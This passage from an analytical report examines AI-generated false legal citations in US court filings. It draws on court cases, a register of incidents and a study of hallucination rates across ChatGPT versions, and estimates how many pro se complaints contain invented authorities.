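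Of the 117 rows with a named tool, about 57 mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 Claude, 6 Microsoft's Copilot, 5 Google's Gemini and 3 Perplexity. Roughly another 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel, Lexis or Spellbook. Few rows include a version. The tool also seems to be named less often now, in 20% of lawyers' cases compared with the 30% Pfefferkorn found a year earlier.

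The tool named in a case may not be the one that made the error. Social Science Space notes that the tools named include Grammarly, which many people use only for proofreading. In *Noland*, the lawyer wrote his brief with ChatGPT and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok. Counting every tool mentioned would add one case to each of the four.

Ranking the products would require figures on how much lawyers use each one, even if the labels were perfect. ChatGPT has about four times as many rows as Claude (57 against 14). If lawyers drafted four times as many filings with ChatGPT, the two products would have about the same number of recorded cases per filing. If they drafted ten times as many, Claude's rate would be about two and a half times ChatGPT's. General market shares would not be enough, because lawyers may choose different tools from the public and use them for different work.

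The 470 rows without a name add to the uncertainty. If 43 of them involved Claude and none involved ChatGPT, the two would have the same number of cases. That split is unlikely, but the smaller gaps, such as the one between Copilot and Gemini, could easily reverse.

### One brief with a known tool and one without

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit judges noticed that the main brief by Steven Howe, Farris's court-appointed lawyer, had the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results". This revealed that he had used CoCounsel, the AI assistant that Thomson Reuters sells with Westlaw.

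All the authorities the judges questioned were real, but three quotations attributed to them were false. Howe's brief also cited *United States v. Washington* as a case in which the court had reversed a similar increase in the sentence, when the court had upheld it. Howe explained that a staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel to create a first draft, and that he had then worked on the draft for six hours. He admitted that the AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not checked them properly.

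The opinion gives an unusually full account, but it names only the product, not the language model inside it or the version. Howe's office acquired CoCounsel in August 2025 and the judges questioned his briefs in February 2026, so the drafts could date from any time in those six months. The Sixth Circuit also warned that tools from trusted legal companies can make mistakes, citing the study by Magesh and colleagues, which predates this version of CoCounsel.

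In the second case, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, the court never found the source of the errors. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) listed 16 false quotations and five other serious misstatements in a reply brief by the lawyer Heather Hersh. Hersh first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. When the court asked which versions she meant, she named Google Scholar, CourtListener, Justia, FindLaw, Casetext and vLex.

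The judges found that Google Scholar has no case summaries and that the summaries on CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw did not contain the quotations. Casetext and vLex are generative AI products, but Elrod did not establish whether either had produced the errors. Hersh admitted using AI to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs, but the court concluded that AI had drafted much or all of the brief and fined her $2,500. A compiler could reasonably enter Casetext, vLex or no name for this case. Casetext has also since become part of CoCounsel, so one product could appear in the register under two names.

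People who have to explain a false citation have an incentive to name whichever tool makes their explanation more acceptable. A lawyer who lists respected databases seems to have done ordinary research, while one who claims to have been fooled by ChatGPT is easy to believe because judges have known since *Mata* that it can invent cases. Some people also call any chatbot "ChatGPT". Nobody has measured how often any of this happens, and the effects would distort the counts in different directions.

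The delay between drafting and judgment makes it even harder to link a case to a model. Hersh filed her brief about five months before the court fined her in February 2026. According to the version names in the study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 dates from 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.1 from 13 November. Someone who drafted a brief with the free version of ChatGPT in September would therefore have used GPT-5, but a court order in February would come three months after GPT-5.1 replaced it. When new models are released this often, court orders from a single month can involve several of them. The filing date would be a better guide to the model than the order date, but someone would have to look it up in each docket.

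### Eight versions of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues avoided these problems by giving the same drafting tasks to eight known models. The oldest was a GPT-3.5 model from November 2023 and the newest was GPT-5.1. Each had been the default model for free users of the ChatGPT website, so pro se litigants and many lawyers probably used them.

The researchers collected real filings that contained AI-generated errors and worked backwards to prompts that could have produced them. One of the 92 prompts concerns a plaintiff who wants to sue without paying court fees. It asks for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation against her, lists her arguments about her finances, and tells the model to cite relevant cases. The models produced more than 8,000 citations, an average of about 11 per document if each model answered each prompt once.

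The researchers checked the citations in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted one as hallucinated if the case did not exist, or if the name and the location belonged to different cases. For example, *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, counts as hallucinated because the decision at that location is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*. They did not check quotations, or whether a case supported the argument, so these are minimum rates:

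| Model | Hallucination rate per citation |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 versions | About 25% |
| GPT-4o, best version of mid-2024 | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% |

Liu and colleagues give the rates for the other versions only in a chart. GPT-5.1 hallucinated about five times as often as the best GPT-4o version, but about a quarter as often as GPT-3.5. A register row that lists the tool as "ChatGPT" could refer to any of these models, whose error rates differ by up to a factor of about 20.

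The rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is probably not due to chance. If the citations were spread evenly, each model gave about 1,000, of which about 12 were false for the best GPT-4o version and 66 for GPT-5.1. The researchers tested the difference by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling their own results to see how much the rates vary, and obtained a p-value of 0.001. They compared GPT-5.1 with the best earlier version, and the lowest of several measured rates is usually low partly by luck. But the result is still significant after a strict correction for all 28 possible pairs of the eight models, because 28 × 0.001 is 0.028, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

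Clustering is a more serious concern. If a few documents contained most of GPT-5.1's 66 errors, the evidence would be weaker than if the 1,000 citations were independent. A bootstrap accounts for this only if it draws whole documents rather than single citations, and Liu and colleagues do not say which they used. The two prompts they print are also variations on the same objection by the same plaintiff, so the 92 prompts may be less varied than readers would expect from their number.

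They also do not say whether the models could search the web, how much randomness they allowed in the answers, or how much reasoning the GPT-5 models did before answering. (The settings in their appendix are for a separate test of citation-checking software.) They list the models under OpenAI's names for developers, which suggests that they queried the models directly, without search unless they added it. The ChatGPT website can search, and in other tests search sharply reduced the number of invented authorities. The 6.57% may therefore apply to GPT-5.1 without search, and a litigant who used the website in November 2025 may have received fewer false citations.

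### More citations in each document

A model with a lower hallucination rate per citation can still invent as many citations per document if it cites more cases. Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases in each document, but they show the averages only as bars on a chart with a scale from 0 to 24. The next table combines their hallucination rates with hypothetical citation counts within that range. The last column assumes that errors are independent.

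| Model | Rate per citation | Citations per document (invented) | False citations per document | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25% | 5 | 1.25 | 76% |
| GPT-4o, best version | 1.23% | 10 | 0.12 | 12% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 20 | 1.31 | 74% |

With these counts, a GPT-5.1 document contains slightly more false citations than a GPT-3.5 document, although the share of its citations that are false is about three quarters lower.

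Whether this happened depends on the true averages. GPT-5.1 would need 3.8 times as many citations as GPT-3.5 (25 / 6.57) to produce as many false ones. With 24 citations per document, the top of the scale, GPT-5.1 would produce about 1.6 false ones. GPT-3.5 would produce that many with just over six citations, so if it averaged more than that, GPT-5.1 was better per document as well as per citation.

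The comparison with GPT-4o is clearer. The best GPT-4o version was almost certainly better than GPT-3.5 on both measures, because it would have needed 20 times as many citations to match GPT-3.5's false citations per document, which is hardly possible on that scale. It was also better than GPT-5.1 on both, unless GPT-5.1 gave less than a fifth as many citations. The chart shows the number of citations rising with newer models, however.

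Longer lists of cases take more time to check, even when every case is real. Liu and colleagues compare this to the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that using coal more efficiently would increase total consumption. If AI makes drafting cheaper, people may file more documents with more citations in each, and a clerk who looks up every citation will have more work whatever the error rate. A clerk who checks only a sample is more likely to miss false citations when they are rarer. Checking five random citations has a 76% chance of finding a false one at GPT-3.5's error rate, but only a 29% chance at GPT-5.1's.

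Some models also cite more obscure cases than others. The median citation count of a case was over 500 for GPT-3.5 and 105 for one GPT-4o version. Citing more obscure cases can raise a model's hallucination rate even if its memory has not got worse. Suppose a model gets 1% of famous cases wrong and 10% of obscure ones. Its overall rate is 1.9% if a tenth of its citations are to obscure cases, and 5.5% if half are.

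The fame of the cited cases does not explain GPT-5.1's higher hallucination rate. As a group, the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases, yet the early ones had the lowest rates. The higher rate must have another cause, such as a greater tendency to guess or a difference in settings.

The figures for GPT-3.5 may also be misleading. An invented case has no citation count, so the medians presumably include only real cases. GPT-3.5 may also have tried to cite obscure cases but got them wrong, which would leave mostly landmark cases in the count. Part of the apparent shift would then be an improvement, because newer models could correctly recall cases that GPT-3.5 could not.

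### Is the problem fading?

Liu and colleagues conclude that false legal citations are "not a temporary artifact of early LLMs" and that the trends will not correct themselves as models improve. In a blog post about the study, they claim more narrowly that hallucination rates in free and low-cost models are "likely not improving" for legal work.

The narrower claim fits the evidence better, though even that rests on few models. The experiment shows that a newer default model can be worse than an older one, so a new release doesn't automatically reduce the problem. But it covers one company, and the last part of the trend depends on two GPT-5 models. If the researchers had stopped in August 2024, after a fall from 25% to 1.23%, they could have concluded that the problem was almost solved. Testing the next model after GPT-5.1 could have changed the conclusion again.

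Every prompt also imitates a filing in which some AI tool had already failed, so the rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary requests. This matters less for the comparison between models, since they all received the same prompts. Any bias probably favours GPT-5.1, because many of the original filings must have come from older models.

In *Fletcher*, Elrod writes that the hallucination problem "has no end in sight" because it arises from how AI programs are trained and built. She cites OpenAI's summary of research by Kalai and colleagues, who attribute part of the problem to tests that reward guessing. But developers can change those tests. The drop in the rate between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o also took less than a year, so the rate is not fixed by the technology.

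Elrod has better support for her observation that the errors are now often false quotations and misstatements of real cases. Her lists of the errors in *Fletcher* and *Farris* include no invented cases. Liu and colleagues would probably have recorded a hallucination rate of zero for both briefs, because they checked only whether each case existed under the right name. A fall in their measure could therefore mean that models had become reliable, or that their errors had shifted to kinds the measure doesn't count.

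The experiment is now a year old, and nobody seems to have published results for the same prompts on 2026 models. The Thai test by Akarajaradwong and colleagues included recent models. The leading ones almost never invented a statute section, even when answering from memory, but some small ones often did.

The choice of model can therefore matter more than the year. A lawyer who pays for a leading model may see almost no invented authorities, while a tenant with a free chatbot may get a small model that invents many. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies should check legal citations automatically for free users, or switch them to a more advanced model when they ask a high-stakes legal question. Either change could reduce the number of invented cases in court without any new model.

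### How often the newest models guess

Recent figures on guessing come from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models. Its AA-Omniscience test covers general facts, not legal citations. The firm calculates how often a model that fails to answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. It published the first three results below in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and the fourth in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

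| Model | Share of unknown answers that it guessed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |

Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. Like the Misleading Answer Rate in *LegalCiteBench*, it leaves out correct answers, so a model with a higher rate can give fewer wrong answers overall. If one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the other ten, it gives about six wrong answers. If another answers only 50 correctly and gives wrong answers to 20% of the rest, it gives ten.

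The differences are still too large to ignore, and they do not follow a simple trend over time. The firm published all four results within about a month, and they range from 4% to 59%. Two models in the Gemini 4 family differ by a factor of almost three. A company's decisions about when a model should decline to answer may affect these figures more than its release date does.

Three of the four models also appear in the Thai test. They rank in the same order there as in the table, though with only three models this may be a coincidence. The rates are very different. Opus 5.5 guessed on half of the general questions it could not answer, but only one in 500 of the statute sections it cited did not exist. A model has little need to guess about a national statute it knows well.

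When a lawyer asks for a case to support a weak argument and no such case exists, the model has nothing to recall, so the result depends on whether it reports that it has no case to cite.

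## Predicting the court record from test results

Multiplying a model's error rate in a test by the amount of AI drafting should predict how many filings with false citations reach the courts. Pro se complaints in US federal courts are a good place to try this because Cohen-Sasson has estimated how many there are and how many show signs of AI drafting.

### From a test to a number of complaints

Pro se plaintiffs brought an average of 6,423 cases a quarter after ChatGPT's release. If AI drafted 13.9% of their complaints, that makes about 893. Suppose each complaint cites five cases, and each citation has the 6.57% chance of being false that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1. The chance of at least one false citation is then

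1 − 0.9343⁵ ≈ 29%

so the courts should receive about 257 complaints with a false citation every quarter. Each part of this calculation rests on an assumption:

| Assumption | Why it may be wrong |
|---|---|
| AI drafts 13.9% of all pro se complaints | The figure comes from free-prose complaints in two categories of case. With complaints on court forms included it is 9.8%, which would give 181 complaints instead of 257 |
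| AI drafting leaves a visible style | People who use AI only for research, translation or light editing may leave no trace |
| Each complaint cites five cases | This is a guess |
| Each citation has a 6.57% chance of being false | The test prompts imitated filings that had already gone wrong, and the count leaves out false quotations and misrepresented authorities |
| Errors are independent | They cluster |
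| Nobody corrects the draft | Some filers do |

I guessed five case citations per complaint, fewer than the 11 or so per document that the models gave in the test, because the prompts that Liu and colleagues print ask for objections to a judge's recommendation, which need more legal argument than a complaint. Five would be about one in six of the 30 or so citations, including statutes and regulations, in a 5,000-word AI-style complaint.

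### What the register contains

Charlotin's list has seven entries for pro se litigants in federal district courts between 11 and 30 July 2025. At that pace, there would be about 32 in a quarter (7 × 92/20). Because the sample is small, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from 13 to 66. The copy of the list dates from 2026, so reporting delay should have little effect on the count.

UIC Law Library counted 367 federal cases with AI errors in 2025, or about 92 a quarter, for lawyers and pro se litigants together. Pro se litigants account for 59% of the register's US rows, by Vaquill AI's count. If their share of the federal cases is the same, they account for about 54 a quarter, so the estimate of 32 may be somewhat low.

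The register has no column for the type of document, so readers have to open the court files to identify the complaints. At least two of the seven entries seem to concern filings made after the complaint. In *Malone-Bey v. Lauderdale County School Board*, which has four invented cases, the plaintiff was trying to disqualify the other side's law firm. In *Deleman v. HighLevel*, the plaintiff filed certificates of AI use with documents 29 to 31 on the docket, and a complaint is almost always document 1. In a case outside the July entries, a magistrate judge in Oklahoma fined the pro se plaintiff Oscar Brownfield $500 over fictitious cases in a motion, according to Bloomberg Government.

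If all seven entries concerned complaints, the register would contain about one in eight of the 257 that the calculation predicts. If only two did, it would contain about one in 28.

### Reasons for the gap

Ordinary losses at each step between an error and a recorded decision could explain a ratio of one in eight. If filers left half of the errors in, readers noticed half of those, and half of the noticed errors led to a decision in the register, one complaint in eight would be recorded. Readers could easily notice a smaller share of the errors in complaints, since many of these cases end before the defendant answers.

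The filers may also have used ChatGPT with web search, which the models in the test may have lacked.

The dates don't match either, because GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025 and nobody could have used it for a filing that a judge discussed in July. At the 1.23% rate of the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024, the calculation predicts only 54 complaints with a false citation. That is probably too low, because it would mean the register contains 60% of them even though readers miss many false citations.

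One likely reason is that it leaves out everything plaintiffs file after the complaint, which Shah and Levy's docket counts suggest is a lot. Suppose each of the 893 plaintiffs also files one AI-drafted brief with 11 case citations. Each lawsuit then has 16 citations, and even if only 1.23% of citations are false, about 160 lawsuits a quarter would contain at least one false citation. The register's 32 would be a fifth of those, which is more plausible.

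### Changing one input at a time

The next table again covers only complaints. It changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values, except in the last row, which changes all three.

| Input | Complaints with a false citation, low value | Complaints with a false citation, high value |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per citation: 1.23% or 6.57% | 54 | 257 |
| Citations per complaint: 2 or 10 | 113 | 440 |
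| AI share: 7.0% or 27.8% | 129 | 514 |
| All three | 11 | 881 |

These ranges are realistic. Doubling the AI share, for example, has the same effect as doubling the number of AI-drafted complaints, and that number has probably more than doubled already. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 new federal pro se cases "so far in 2026 (as of May)". The count presumably starts in October 2025, because the earlier totals in the same list match Shah and Levy's figures for fiscal years. That makes at least 11,000 cases a quarter. If 18% of them had AI-drafted complaints, the share Shah and Levy found among all filers in early 2026, there would be about 1,980 such complaints a quarter instead of 893.

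Of the three inputs, the rate per citation changes the prediction most, by a factor of almost five. But the detection probability matters more for predicting the register, because nobody has measured it. It could be 5% or 50% on the evidence so far, and that range alone would change the number of recorded cases tenfold.

A change in the record is easier to predict than the record's size, because any factor that stays the same cancels out. UIC Law Library counted more than 220 federal cases in the first quarter of 2026, about 2.4 times the quarterly average for 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share of complaints with AI text rose from 10.5% to 18.0%, and the number of pro se cases per quarter rose by about 6% to 21%, depending on whether the total for 2026 includes May. Together, these increases would multiply the number of AI-drafted pro se complaints by 1.8 to 2.1.

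More AI drafting could therefore account for most of the jump, even if the models' error rate stayed the same. The AI shares come from only 200 complaints a year, so sampling error could explain the rest. The comparison is rough, because UIC's count includes lawyers and courts often rule months after a filing.

### One count, three error rates

The calculation also works backwards. Let q be the chance that a draft with a false citation ends up as a recorded case, which combines the filer's own check, detection, the judge's decision to write and the register's search (q = s × d × w × r). To simplify, suppose all 32 recorded cases a quarter concern complaints. Then

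32 = 893 × e × q

so e × q is about 3.6%. Many pairs of values fit, including those for three very different kinds of model:

| Model | Rate per citation | Complaints with a false citation | Share recorded (q) that gives 32 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best version | 1.23% | 54 | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 257 | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 versions | About 25% | 681 | 5% |

The record would contain the same 32 cases whether courts caught most false citations from a fairly good model or missed nearly all of those from a bad one. More years of data would not help if q stayed unknown, because they would only make the estimate of e × q more precise.

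Since q cannot exceed 100%, the count sets a lower bound on e of 32/893, or 3.6%. Each of those 32 complaints contains at least one false citation, so with five citations per complaint, the rate per citation must be at least 32/(893 × 5), or 0.7%. The lowest rate among the eight ChatGPT models was 1.23%, so the bound excludes none of them. It does exclude a rate of 0.1%, which predicts only four or five such complaints a quarter. The count sets no upper bound, because any higher error rate fits if q is low enough.

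Even this bound depends on the exposure figure. If hidden AI use makes the true number of AI drafts three times as large, both minimums fall to a third. A safer version assumes that AI was used in every pro se lawsuit. Shah and Levy's figures for fiscal year 2025 imply about 11,000 of these a quarter, including those in which only the defendant had no lawyer. Dividing 32 by 11,000 gives a rate of about one in 345. With 13 recorded cases, the low end of the range for chance, the rate is about one in 850. If only some litigants used AI, the rate among them must be higher. Both figures are minimums for the share of lawsuits in which a false citation reached the court, so they reflect the litigants' carelessness as well as the model's errors.

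It also assumes that AI caused the errors. In six of the seven entries from July, the register gives the tool only as "Implied". In the seventh, Deleman admitted using AI, but the entry lists no specific false citation. The inference is strong for *Kholod v. Nationstar Mortgage*, which involved six invented cases, and weaker for the two entries that list only one.

### Why errors cluster

Real citation errors come in groups, but the forward calculation treats each citation as an independent draw. In *Jackson v. Auto-Owners Insurance*, a lawyer cited nine non-existent cases in one response to a motion to dismiss. If every such response had 20 citations, each with an independent 6.57% chance of being false, about one response in 500,000 would have nine or more false citations. Charlotin lists two other cases with nine invented authorities from the same 20 days. Such filings are easier to notice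 than those with a single error, but independent errors would produce almost none of them.

One bad prompt, like Schwartz's request for supporting cases in *Mata*, can affect every citation in a document. A filer who doesn't look up the first citation probably won't look up the others.

Errors also cluster by person. Charlotin says in Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* that many of the pro se litigants fined for AI errors are "also vexatious litigants", people who repeatedly bring baseless cases. Zajradhara, who is in the July list, kept citing invented cases to the Supreme Court of the Northern Mariana Islands after a warning, and the court restricted his right to sue. Such litigants are probably not typical of people who draft with AI, because Cohen-Sasson found that complaints written in an AI style came disproportionately from first-time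 filers.

For a given error rate per citation, fewer complaints contain an error when the errors cluster. The 893 complaints contain about 4,460 citations, of which 293 are false at a rate of 6.57%. If the errors are independent, they fall in 257 complaints. If instead a tenth of the complaints have an error rate of 48% and the rest have 2%, the average is still about 6.6%, but only 163 complaints contain a false citation. In the extreme case, where a complaint's five citations are either all false or all real, the number is 59. Assuming independence therefore makes the forward prediction too high, by a factor of up to about four.

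Clustering by person can have the opposite effect once the calculation includes filers' own checks. Suppose half of users prompt carefully, get an error in 10% of drafts, and leave 10% of those errors in. The other half prompt badly, get an error in 50% of drafts, and leave 90% in. The average error rate is 30% and the average chance of leaving an error in is 50%, so multiplying the averages suggests that 15% of filings contain an error. The true figure is 23%, because the people with the worst drafts are also the least likely to check them.

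The chance of detection also depends on how errors are distributed across filings. If a reader has a 20% chance of noticing each false citation, they will catch a filing with one 20% of the time and a filing with six 74% of the time. The register would then contain many of the worst filings but few of those with a single false citation, even if most filings with errors had only one.
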